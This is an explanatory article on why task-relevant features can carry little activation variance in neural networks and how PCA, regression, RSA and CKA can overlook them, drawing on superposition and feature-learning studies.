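# Task-relevant information in weak activation patterns of neural networks

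## What is a weak activation pattern, and how can it carry information?

An artificial neural network computes its output through a long series of intermediate numbers, which researchers study to learn what information the network has extracted from its input. A single layer of a large language model produces thousands of these numbers for every word it processes, so researchers nearly always start from a summary, such as the directions along which the numbers vary most or the units with the largest values. A weak activation pattern is one that such a summary is likely to omit. It accounts for very little of the variation inside the network, but the network's output may still depend on it. Neuroscientists who record from populations of brain cells face a similar problem, and the two fields share many methods.

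### Activations, features and directions

A neural network is built from units, each of which outputs one number, its activation, for each input. The activations of a layer of 100 units form a vector with 100 entries, which is also a point in a 100-dimensional activation space. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Analysts examine this vector more often than any other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel. Every layer reads the vector and adds its own result, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers have added so far.

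A feature is a property of the input or the task that the network computes, such as whether a noun is plural. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found "feature" hard to define and offered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, while Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour. The broader definition above is more convenient when it is unclear whether the network uses a property.

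A direction is a vector of length one in activation space. Projecting an activation vector onto a direction means multiplying their matching entries and adding the products, which gives a single number. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks tend to represent each feature as its own direction, so that the activation vector is approximately the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's current value. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation with known exceptions, since some features occupy curved or multi-dimensional structures that no single direction captures.

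### Variance, principal components and probes

Suppose a researcher feeds a network many inputs and records one layer's activations for each. Every unit's activation varies across the inputs, and the layer's total variance is the sum of the units' variances. The variance explained by a feature is the share of that total that the feature's value accounts for.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the recorded vectors vary most. These directions are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along its eigenvector, and dividing λᵢ by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that direction's share of the total variance. Analysts usually keep the top few components and discard the rest. They assume that directions of higher variance tend to encode the relevant structure, as *Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe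 Equivariant Feature Extraction* (2025) puts it in a textbook account for physicists. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) finds the same assumption behind many analyses in neuroscience, which treat a signal's variance as a stand-in for its importance.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a model that researchers train to predict some property from another model's intermediate activations. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property consists of a learned direction and a threshold. Unlike PCA, which needs no labels and can therefore find patterns nobody was looking for, a probe needs examples labelled with the feature, so somebody must already suspect that the feature is there.

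### Two features in one layer

A small invented case shows how far variance and information can diverge. A layer of 100 units holds the vector

h = 3a·u + 0.3b·v + noise

where the features a and b are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. The directions u and v are orthogonal and spread evenly over all the units. For instance, every entry of u could be 0.1, while v has 0.1 in half of its entries and −0.1 in the other half. Each unit also has its own independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.05.

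| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Feature a, along u | 9 | 96.4% |
| Feature b, along v | 0.09 | 0.96% |
| Noise, over 100 units | 0.25 | 2.7% |

Feature b thus explains less of the variance than the noise does. An analyst who keeps enough principal components to cover 95% of the variance keeps exactly one, the direction u, and loses b entirely. (With only two features, the second component would in fact be v. A real network may represent more features than the layer has dimensions, and then they cannot all have components of their own.)

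Yet b is easy to read by projecting h onto v, which gives 0.3b plus noise. The contribution of a cancels out because u and v are orthogonal. Half of the units add a little of it to the projection, and the other half subtract the same amount. The noise is spread over 100 dimensions, but only its component along v affects the projection, and that component has a standard deviation of 0.05. The signal is six times as large, so guessing b from the sign of the projection fails about once in a billion trials.

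Reading b from a single unit is far less accurate. b contributes 0.03 to the unit's activation, against noise of 0.05, so even an observer who knows a and subtracts its effect misreads b about 27% of the time. Pooling units reduces the error quickly, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of units and the noise only with its square root. If a is still known, the error falls to about 3% with ten units and to roughly one in 700 with twenty-five.

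Whether b can be read depends on how large its signal is relative to the noise along v. Its share of the total variance mostly reflects how large everything else is. In the example, raising the coefficient of a from 3 to 30 cuts b's share a hundredfold, to 0.01%, but leaves the error along v unchanged. With the coefficient still at 3, raising the noise in each unit from 0.05 to 0.3 only halves b's share, to 0.5%, but increases the error to 16%.

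However, the projection direction must cancel the strong contribution from a. If the direction is tilted by 10 degrees from v towards u, the projection picks up 0.52 from a and only 0.30 from b. Its sign then follows a, so it predicts b no better than a coin toss.

Trained networks show similar imbalances. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear, and generalised perfectly on both. In its last hidden layer, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one about 5%. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports word-level concepts in low-variance directions across 17 language models. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the top principal components of the residual stream in GPT-2, a small older language model, and measured perplexity,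 which falls as next-token prediction improves. Keeping eight of the 768 components preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. With 256 components and 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145. This is a single-author preprint from a company, and the result doesn't show which features the discarded components carry. Perplexity may also have risen partly because later layers received vectors unlike any they met in training. Even so, the result is evidence against treating the last few per cent of variance as dispensable.

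### Four senses of low salience

Writers call information in a network hidden, faint or latent for different reasons. In the case of b, the reason is that it has little variance. A *weak feature* is a task-relevant feature with little variance.

*Thin spread* means that many units each carry a small part of the feature. It differs from low variance, since a is spread just as thinly as b and takes 96.4% of the total. A feature can also have low variance without being thinly spread. If unit 1 alone carries b, with an amplitude of 0.3, and u runs over the other 99 units, b still explains 0.96% of the layer's variance but can be read from unit 1 almost without error. Thin spread should be common in practice. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. In this arrangement, called superposition,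 one unit takes part in many features. In the residual stream, no operation singles out the individual units either, so there is no particular reason to expect a feature to line up with one of them.

Information can also be *held but not expressed*, meaning that the activations contain it but the output does not show it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a language model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model answered YES every time, yet a linear probe on its activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Most of this information was also present in the model's output scores. The difference between its scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time, but every difference fell on the YES side of the decision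 threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues therefore distinguish this kind of miscalibrated output from real concealment, where a probe succeeds but the output scores contain no trace of the answer, and from absence, where the probe also fails.

Threshold errors cannot fully explain why probes outperform a model's outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured a model's knowledge of a fact by how often it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, which doesn't change if a constant is added to every score. Across three language models, scores from a probe on the internal activations still beat the best scores from output probabilities by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% to 57% depending on the model. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer first even though the model had not produced it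 once in 1,000 attempts. These results call for caution because Villuri and colleagues found that when models write their answers freely, a few surface properties of the text can predict correctness as well as a probe or better. Neither study depends on the hidden information having little variance, since a feature can account for most of a layer's variance and still never affect the output.

Finally, the information may be *stored outside current activations*. A network's weights hold much of what it has learned, and a transformer also keeps a key-value cache of vectors from earlier tokens, which it uses when processing later ones. Neuroscientists have proposed a similar mechanism called activity-silent memory, in which temporary changes to synapses hold information for seconds without steady firing. If b is stored elsewhere, no decoder can recover it from h, and projecting h onto v returns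 only noise until the network brings b back into its activations.

### Present, decodable, used

When people say that a network "represents" a feature, they may mean that the activations contain the information, that some reader can decode it, or that the network uses it. Each claim needs different evidence.

The weakest claim one can make about activations is that they contain information about a feature. In Shannon's information theory, this means that they would reduce the uncertainty about that feature for an observer with unlimited computing power. Such information may be of no practical use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which formally contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher. *A Bayesian Framework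 for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) cites a proof that the vectors BERT, an early transformer language model, computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about any task as the sentence itself. The vectors are therefore guaranteed to contain information about the sentence's grammar, so finding it there is not a discovery about the network.

Decodability is always relative to a reader. Xu and colleagues make this precise by fixing a class V of permitted prediction methods and defining the usable information about Y in X as

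I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average surprise that any method in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity without access to X. When V contains every possible method, the difference between the two is Shannon's measure. For linear regression with a fixed Gaussian error, the difference is the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance that X explains. In the two-feature layer, a method that can use only one unit gets little information about b, although nearly all of it is available from the same activations to a method that can weigh all 100 units.

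The phrase "variance explained" is ambiguous because R² depends on which variable is being predicted. Linear regression gives an R² of 97.3% when predicting b from h, but only 0.96% when predicting h from b. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls a mapping from activations to a property a decoding probe and the reverse mapping an encoding probe, and argues that they answer complementary questions. A feature's share of the variance in a layer is an encoding measure, so a low value is almost no evidence of how well the feature can be decoded.

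A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it, because the probe is not part of the network. Belinkov identifies this as a main limitation of probing. Suppose two networks both contain the layer h, and the next step outputs the sign of v·h in the first network and the sign of u·h in the second. Every probe for b scores the same on both, since their activations are identical, but only the first network uses b. To tell them apart, one has to intervene on h. Reversing its component along v flips the first network's output and leaves the second's unchanged.

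Experiments have found mismatches, in both directions, between what probes can decode and what a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping in vectors from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer carry out arbitrary calculations on data that remain encrypted at every step, as a thought experiment about information that is used but hard to decode. The technique is generally too slow for many practical purposes, which may hint at why networks learn formats that are easier to decode. Lampinen and colleagues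 accept a pattern of activity as a representation only if the expected content can be reliably decoded from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. The nonlinear feature in their small network met both conditions, though it accounted for only 5% of the variance.

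## Why does training give some features so little variance?

In the small network that Lampinen and colleagues described in 2025, the easy, linear feature and the hard, nonlinear one were equally useful, since each determined one output. Yet the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only around 5%, so usefulness cannot explain the difference. The experiment comes from an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024). They trained many variants of the network to find out what causes the difference.

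### An easy feature and a hard one

The network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and applies a simple nonlinear function. It had four hidden layers, the last with 64 units. Its input was a few dozen bits, most of them irrelevant. One output had to copy a bit A, and the other had to give the parity of four different bits:

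f_easy = A

f_hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

Parity is hard to learn because partial knowledge is worthless. Someone who knows three of the four bits can still only guess the answer.

To measure a feature's share of the variance, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the activation vector φ(I) for an input I from the feature's value f(I). With the average activation vector subtracted beforehand, the variance explained is

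R²_f = 1 − E‖W_f f(I) − φ(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖²

where W_f holds the best-fitting coefficients and E is the average over inputs. They fitted the coefficients on one set of held-out inputs and computed R² on another. If a yes-or-no feature is present in half of the inputs, the formula has a simple geometric meaning. Take the average activation vector with the feature and the average without it. A quarter of the squared distance between them, divided by the total variance, is the feature's share.

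The network learned to copy the bit almost at once. Even before training, a linear classifier could read that bit from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. Parity took much longer, but by the end of training the network got both features right on every held-out input. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and it grew fastest while performance on parity was improving. In one network examined unit by unit, the units that ended up with the most information about parity had started with the most information about the easy bit, and their signal for the easy bit grew as they learned parity. In networks with four features to learn, additional hard features likewise raised the variance of the easier ones, while additional easy features reduced the variance of the others.

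### Learning order and the many ways to compute parity

The easy feature may take up more variance because networks learn it first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they had mastered it, and only then added the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, since networks learn it first anyway. When networks started with parity, the harder feature, the gap in variance narrowed but didn't close. Parity explained more variance at first, but the easy feature overtook it soon after the networks began training on both.

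Order matters plausibly because the network learns the second feature starting from weights that the first has already shaped. Once a signal produces the right output, the training error produces little gradient that would shrink it. If the network learns parity first, parity can take up a larger share of the variance before the network learns the other feature.

The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in different ways. Take the exclusive-or of two bits, which is true when exactly one of them is 1. One network might compute "at least one" and "both", and then combine them. Another might compute "X without Y" and "Y without X". These intermediate results form two codes, each lacking information that the other contains, so no transformation fully converts one into the other. By contrast, all the natural ways to represent a copied bit are linearly equivalent.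 Lampinen and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that a network with room for several codes tends to spread the variance of a nonlinear computation across them, leaving less for each.

R² misses much of this activity because it counts only the variance that parity's own value predicts. Suppose a unit outputs the sum W + X + Y + Z, a natural first step towards computing parity. The sum averages 2 whether parity is even or odd, so parity explains none of the unit's variance, even if the unit is used only to compute parity.

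To count such activity, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the single parity value in the regression with 16 labels, one for each combination of the four bits. Every function of those bits is a linear function of the labels, so the regression picks up the sum and any other intermediate code that doesn't mix in other inputs. The gap between the easy and the hard feature then depended on the training order:

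| Training order | Gap, counting parity alone | Gap, counting all 16 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Large | Still large |
| Parity first | Smaller | None, or slightly in favour of the hard feature |

The variance gap between parity and the easy feature has two causes. Parity's variance is divided among several codes, so parity's value predicts only part of it. Under joint training, the network also learns the easy feature first, which widens the gap. Counting all the patterns corrects for the first cause and training parity first corrects for the second, but the gap closes only when both are applied.

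The second correction can overcount, though, because the variance explained by the 16 labels includes everything the layer retains about the four bits, whether or not it helps to compute parity. Even in untrained networks, the labels explained more variance than the easy feature did. Some of the activity that closed the gap may therefore be useless for the task. Both corrections also require knowing the relevant inputs in advance, and the first requires retraining the network, so Lampinen and colleagues don't expect them to scale to a language model or a brain.

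### Rarity, position and the number of answers

Besides difficulty, a feature's frequency in the training data affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, MLPs learned two copied bits and two parities. One feature of each kind was 1 in half of the training examples, and the other was 1 in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features effectively receive more training updates.

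Some of this effect is arithmetic. If a feature is present in a fraction p of the inputs and shifts the activation vector by a distance d, it contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. This contribution is 0.25d² for the common feature and 0.09d² for the rare one. The rare feature would therefore contribute only 36% as much variance even if both shifted the activations by the same distance.

The remaining two causes appeared in small transformers with an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one at a time. In one task, the models read a string of letters and answered eight yes-or-no questions about different stretches of it, such as whether a stretch matched a target sequence. The order of the questions varied randomly across 128 datasets. In the decoder's last layer, features that the model reported earlier tended to explain more variance. This may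 be because the decoder receives its previous answers as input, which adds variance at later steps. The order made little difference in the encoder.

In the other task, the models answered questions about English sentences generated from a simple grammar. The identity of a noun, which has many possible values, explained far more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. The tone of the sentence (positive, neutral or negative) likewise explained more than its tense, which was either past or present. This makes sense because each possible answer has its own output unit, so the last layer has to keep many nouns apart but only has to separate two groups for grammatical number.

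### Exceptions

These tendencies have exceptions. When transformers classified strings of nested brackets, the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most variance in the decoder's last layer, but the maximum nesting depth explained the most in the encoder. The models learned some of these features better than others, but a model's accuracy on a feature was not clearly correlated with how much variance the feature explained.

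Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image. Colour is the easiest, since any single pixel of the object reveals it, and plain convolutional networks gave it the most variance. ResNets, whose shortcut connections add each block's input to its output, reversed this bias and strongly favoured shape, although they too learned colour first and shape last. The shortcuts may be responsible, perhaps because recognising a shape requires combining information from a large area. However, adding shortcuts to MLPs did not shift their bias, and ResNets favoured colour and texture when the images contained two additional objects that the networks had to ignore.

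Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can also reverse the result. With moderate dropout and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the hard feature had slightly more variance in fully trained MLPs. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the easy feature still had more variance. The reversal appeared only at the very end of training, well after the networks had learned to generalise on parity, and it did not occur in the transformers trained on letter strings. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect networks trained on complex tasks, which rarely reach full convergence, to give easy features more variance.

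### Why a small signal can be enough

The training error depends on the network's outputs and not directly on the variance in its hidden layers. A later layer can therefore make up for a small signal with large weights. Suppose the average activation vectors for odd and even parity lie a distance d apart. An output weight of size g along the line between them makes their output scores differ by g·d. Halving d and doubling g leaves this difference unchanged.

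In the small network, the easy feature had about ten times the variance of the hard one. Variance grows with the square of distance, so the easy feature's average activations were only about √10, or 3.2, times as far apart as the hard feature's. Output weights about three times as large along the hard feature's direction would give both features the same influence on their outputs. These larger weights would also explain why smaller pushes to the activations were enough to flip the network's answer on parity.

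Amplification does not improve the signal relative to the noise, because the same weights multiply everything else along that direction, so it works when little else varies there. It also doesn't help a new network that hasn't yet learned suitable weights. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the MLP's activations to predict a label that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A network can therefore use a weak feature even though classifiers later trained on its activations may rely mainly on a stronger one.

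Large differences in amplification also occur in a real language model. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, added perturbations of equal size to the final layer of GPT-2 small and measured how much its predictions changed. The average change was 0.12 nats along the eight directions of highest variance, 0.56 along random directions, and 6.0 along the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive. The last figure is high by construction, because Quemy chose those directions for their effect on the output. The comparison with random directions is more informative because it shows that the output weights respond unusually weakly to the directions of highest variance.

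In earlier layers, the output weights are a poor guide to which directions the network amplifies. Quemy kept only 64 directions of layer 6 and got a perplexity of 264 with the directions that had the largest direct effect on the output scores, but 130 with those that had the highest variance. Quemy attributes this difference to the layers in between amplifying directions that have little direct effect on the output scores.

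For GPT-2, Salfati instead reports that sensitivity is roughly equal along all 768 principal directions when averaged over tokens. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the network's sensitivity to it, so if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be proportional to variance. That is hard to reconcile with the damage Salfati found after discarding low-variance directions. The two studies don't directly contradict each other because they used different perturbation sizes and measures of change, but Quemy's result fits the amplification argument better.

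### Superposition

Learning order and difficulty explain why one feature gets less variance than another. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, can make every feature's share small. If a layer's activation vector is a sum of contributions from independent features, their shares of the variance add up to 100%, however much their directions overlap. With 10,000 features in a layer of 768 dimensions, the average share is 0.01%. Without superposition, the layer could hold at most 768 features, so the average share would be at least 0.13%.

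Elhage and colleagues studied when networks do this in a model that compresses a list of n feature values, x, into a vector h with fewer dimensions and then reconstructs the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and its length indicates how strongly the model represents that feature. Without the ReLU, the model keeps only the most important features, much as PCA would, and only as many as h has dimensions. Adding the ReLU lets it keep more features than that if they are sparse enough.

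Two features can share one dimension if W = [1, −1]. The first feature then makes h positive and the second makes it negative. When only one is active, the ReLU sets the other's negative output to zero, so both are reconstructed correctly. When both are active, they cancel out and the model makes an error. But if each is independently active in 5% of inputs, both are active in only 0.25%, so the benefit of storing a second feature can outweigh the errors from this interference.

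Elhage and colleagues define the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each member of an opposing pair scores 1/2, and a feature that the model has not learned scores 0. Five equal features in two dimensions form a pentagon and receive 2/5 each. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five rarer, the others moved towards it and it received less space. Past a certain point, the model dropped it altogether.

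A rarer feature has less variance even if its direction stays the same length. In this model, a feature that is active in 5% of inputs has a variance of 0.016, compared with 0.083 for one that is always active. Features that are identical in every respect can also end up with unequal shares of the variance. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, a 2026 study, equally common features in narrow models split into two groups, one with vectors of appreciable length and one with vectors close to zero. In wide models, every feature had a vector of appreciable length.

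Superposition also limits how much a network can usefully amplify a weak feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states that a stored feature is useful only to the extent that its value can be read back despite interference. A weight that multiplies a weak feature by ten also multiplies any interference from neighbouring features by ten. The model of Elhage and colleagues removes small interference with a learned negative bias b, which pushes it below zero so that the ReLU outputs zero.

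Superposition would clearly be useful in large language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that these models must represent more than 50,000 tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. But Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in these models is still a hypothesis.

### Evidence from larger models

Lampinen and colleagues trained small models on synthetic classification tasks. Because they designed the data, they could make the features statistically independent and give them equal roles. In a model trained on natural data, a feature's difficulty, frequency and usefulness all vary together, so their effects on its variance are much harder to separate.

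In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Bethune and colleagues (2024) tracked over 10,000 features in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Complex features tended to appear later in training than simple ones, as in the small networks. But the network also relied more on simple features for its decisions, and its most important features became simpler during training. A complex feature with little variance in such a network may therefore really matter less, a possibility that Lampinen and colleagues had designed their experiments to rule out.

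*Position* (2026) reviews findings that as language models train, their predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples, across model sizes and architectures. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) links learning order to variance by hypothesising that the language of a text will dominate a model's activations if it is both easy to recognise and useful for prediction.

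Rarity also matters at this scale. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a strong correlation between how often the subjects and objects of a factual relation, such as countries and their capitals, appear together in a model's training data and whether the model represents that relation linearly. Quemy found that eight coordinates of GPT-2's final layer were enough to predict the median token in the most frequent quarter, but the median token in the rarest quarter needed more than 128. Both results are correlational, and neither study measured how much variance a particular feature explains.

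Transformers may also fail to learn some hard features at all. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained MLPs and transformers on noisy parity tasks and found that the transformers were more strongly biased toward simple features. This bias protected them from overfitting, but they had difficulty learning complex features that were highly predictive, even with a lot of data and training time. The 2024 experiments mostly concern features that a network has learned well, so they cannot show how often transformers fail to learn hard ones.

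In large models, training may also keep variance low along the directions that determine the output because strong variation there would disturb the scores of the leading candidate tokens. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) proposes this explanation and reports angles of roughly 73 to 82 degrees between the direction of the predicted token and the main axes of variance in the final layer. The angles alone are weak evidence for it, because most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

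Finally, a few dominant directions can shrink every other feature's share of the variance. Quemy found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small. All features outside those two directions share the remaining 10%, however easy or common they are. A small Pythia model needs 309 directions to reach 90%. A small Qwen model needs 335 in its final layer but only one in its middle layer. Quemy attributes the location of these concentrations to architecture.

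## Which standard summaries of activations miss weak features?

Low variance makes a feature hard to detect only in analyses that weight features by variance. Most standard analyses do this, some in proportion to the variance and some in proportion to its square, while others drop everything below a variance cutoff. In the two-feature layer from earlier, h = 3a·u + 0.3b·v + noise, flipping a moves the activation vector by a distance of 6, while flipping b moves it by only 0.6. The squared distance between inputs that differ only in a is thus 100 times the squared distance between inputs that differ only in b.

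### Keeping the largest components or units

PCA loses information only when analysts drop components, as they do when they keep just the first few. Lampinen and colleagues tested this on a small network that had learned to output the value of one bit (the easy feature) and the parity of four others. They kept only the top components of its last hidden layer and computed the network's outputs from those. With two components, accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but accuracy on parity stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature dropped first.

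Keeping any fixed number of top principal components can miss a hard feature, because the feature's rank depends on what else the network has learned. In a network with one easy feature, the third component separated the inputs by parity, the hard feature. Each additional easy feature moved parity one component lower, to the sixth with four easy features. A plot of the first two components showed clear clusters for the easy features and no sign of parity.

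A truncated network can also pass a test even if the discarded components matter for other inputs. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work that simplified transformers by keeping only the top components of the keys and queries, the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which. The simplified models behaved correctly on familiar data but failed on harder test sets, possibly because those sets depended on features in the discarded components.

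t-SNE, a popular method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions, places each point near its closest neighbours and largely disregards the distances between remote groups. Variance matters only through the distances that determine which points are neighbours. In the two-feature layer, noise puts two inputs with the same a and b at a squared distance of about 0.5, give or take 0.07. A difference in b raises this to 0.86, so t-SNE should split each cluster for a into two. If the noise in each unit rises from 0.05 to 0.3, however, it contributes about 18, give or take 2.5, and swamps the 0.36 from b. Projecting onto v would still recover b 84% of the time.

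In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, t-SNE showed parity more clearly than the top principal components did when the network had learned only one easy feature. With four easy features, parity was hard to see in the t-SNE plot too.

Selecting the most active units can be even riskier when a single unit carries a weak feature. In the earlier variant of the layer, unit 1 alone carries b and the other 99 units carry a. Before noise, unit 1 has a variance of 0.0900 and each of the others has a variance of 0.0909, so any selection by variance drops unit 1 first.

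An analyst can miss a weak feature even after selecting units that carry it. In the small network, Lampinen and colleagues found that most units responded to the easy feature. Even the units that carried information about parity tended to have more of their activity explained by the easy feature than by parity, especially the most active ones. An analyst who labelled each unit by the feature that best explained its activity would therefore overlook their role in parity. Harder features also tended to depend on fewer units, which makes a selection more likely to leave those units out.

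### Regression onto activations

A regression onto activations predicts each unit's activation from a set of variables, such as task features or another system's activations. The usual score is R², the share of the activations' variance that the variables together explain.

Squared errors add up across orthogonal directions, so a feature's contribution to R² is proportional to its variance. In the two-feature layer, predicting the activations from a alone gives an R² of 96.4%, and adding b raises it to only 97.3%. Rescaling every unit to the same variance is a common precaution, but it makes no difference here because all 100 units already have the same variance. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct activations from a few directions at a time, usually minimise a squared error too.

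In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how high similarity scores can go without the relevant information. They started with random synthetic data and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys watched moving coloured dots and had to judge either colour or motion, depending on a cue. During the adjustment, the researchers checked whether a linear classifier could tell from the synthetic data which judgement the task required. For recordings from the frontal eye field, regression without regularisation or cross-validation gave scores near the maximum of 1, although the classifier still did worse on the synthetic data than on the recordings. Cross-validation and regularisation did not reliably solve the problem.

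The experiment shows that a model can have this defect and still get a high similarity score. It cannot show how often real models have the defect, because researchers do not normally build models by maximising such a score. Very different AI models predict brain activity about equally well, and Lampinen and colleagues explain this in a related way, suggesting that all of them may match the brain mainly on its simplest features. This is speculative because brains learn by different rules and have to conserve energy, which could change how they distribute variance among features.

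### Distances between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without matching their units. For each system, the analyst builds a matrix of the distances between its activations for every pair of inputs. The similarity score is the correlation between the two matrices.

In the two-feature layer without noise, the squared distance between two inputs is 36 if only a differs, 0.36 if only b differs, and 36.36 if both do. Over many random pairs of inputs, these distances have a correlation of 0.99995 with those from a layer that represents a in the same way but lacks b, and 0.01 with those from a layer that represents only b. RSA would therefore score a network that computes both features as almost identical to one that computes only a, and almost unrelated to one that computes only b.

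Trained networks gave similar results. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on both an easy and a hard task with networks trained on only one of them, using five networks for each combination. The networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to those trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to one another, and in some comparisons they looked more like networks trained only on easy tasks than like each other.

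One reason is that two networks may compute the same hard feature using different codes. They may also retain similar signals about the raw input, which would make them resemble an easy-task network that copies input bits. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance left the overall pattern unchanged, as did comparing the ranks of the distances instead of their values. The two-feature layer shows why cosine distance need not help. Without noise, its activation vectors have the same length for all inputs, so dividing by length leaves the 100-to-1 ratio unchanged.

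These results also complicate the use of a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score a model could achieve. Neuroscientists often derive it from how well one individual's brain activity predicts another's. The same calculation across the networks trained on several hard tasks would give a ceiling so low that a network trained only on easy tasks could exceed it without solving any of the hard ones.

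### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares relations between inputs, but it usually starts from dot products instead of distances. For two activation matrices X and Y, with one row per input, one column per unit and the column averages subtracted, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs, so CKA measures how well these dot products agree between the two layers.

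CKA squares the variance λᵢ of each principal component, which makes it much less sensitive to weak features. The CKA between a layer and a copy with some components deleted is the square root of the ratio of Σλᵢ² over the remaining components to Σλᵢ² over all of them. Without noise, feature a has a variance of 9 and b has a variance of 0.09. Feature b has a hundredth of a's variance but only a ten-thousandth of its weight after squaring, so deleting b gives a CKA of √(81 / 81.0081), or about 0.99995.

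Cloos and colleagues derived a similar rule. When component k is replaced with random noise of equal variance, CKA falls by about λ_k² / Σλᵢ². Normalised Bures similarity (NBS), a related measure that adds up singular values instead of their squares, falls by about λ_k / Σλᵢ.

The angular Procrustes distance is the arccosine of NBS. It measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best rotation, and it responds more strongly than NBS to small differences because the arccosine is steep near a perfect match. A fourth approach, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, along which the projections correlate most strongly. Standard CCA ignores variance because correlation does not depend on scale.

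The table compares the noise-free two-feature layer with a copy that lacks one feature. The regression score measures how well the copy predicts the original. The Procrustes distance is rescaled so that 1 means a perfect match.

| Measure | Without b | Without a |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| RSA with squared distances | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| Regression, R² | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Angular Procrustes score | 0.937 | 0.063 |
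| CCA, mean correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

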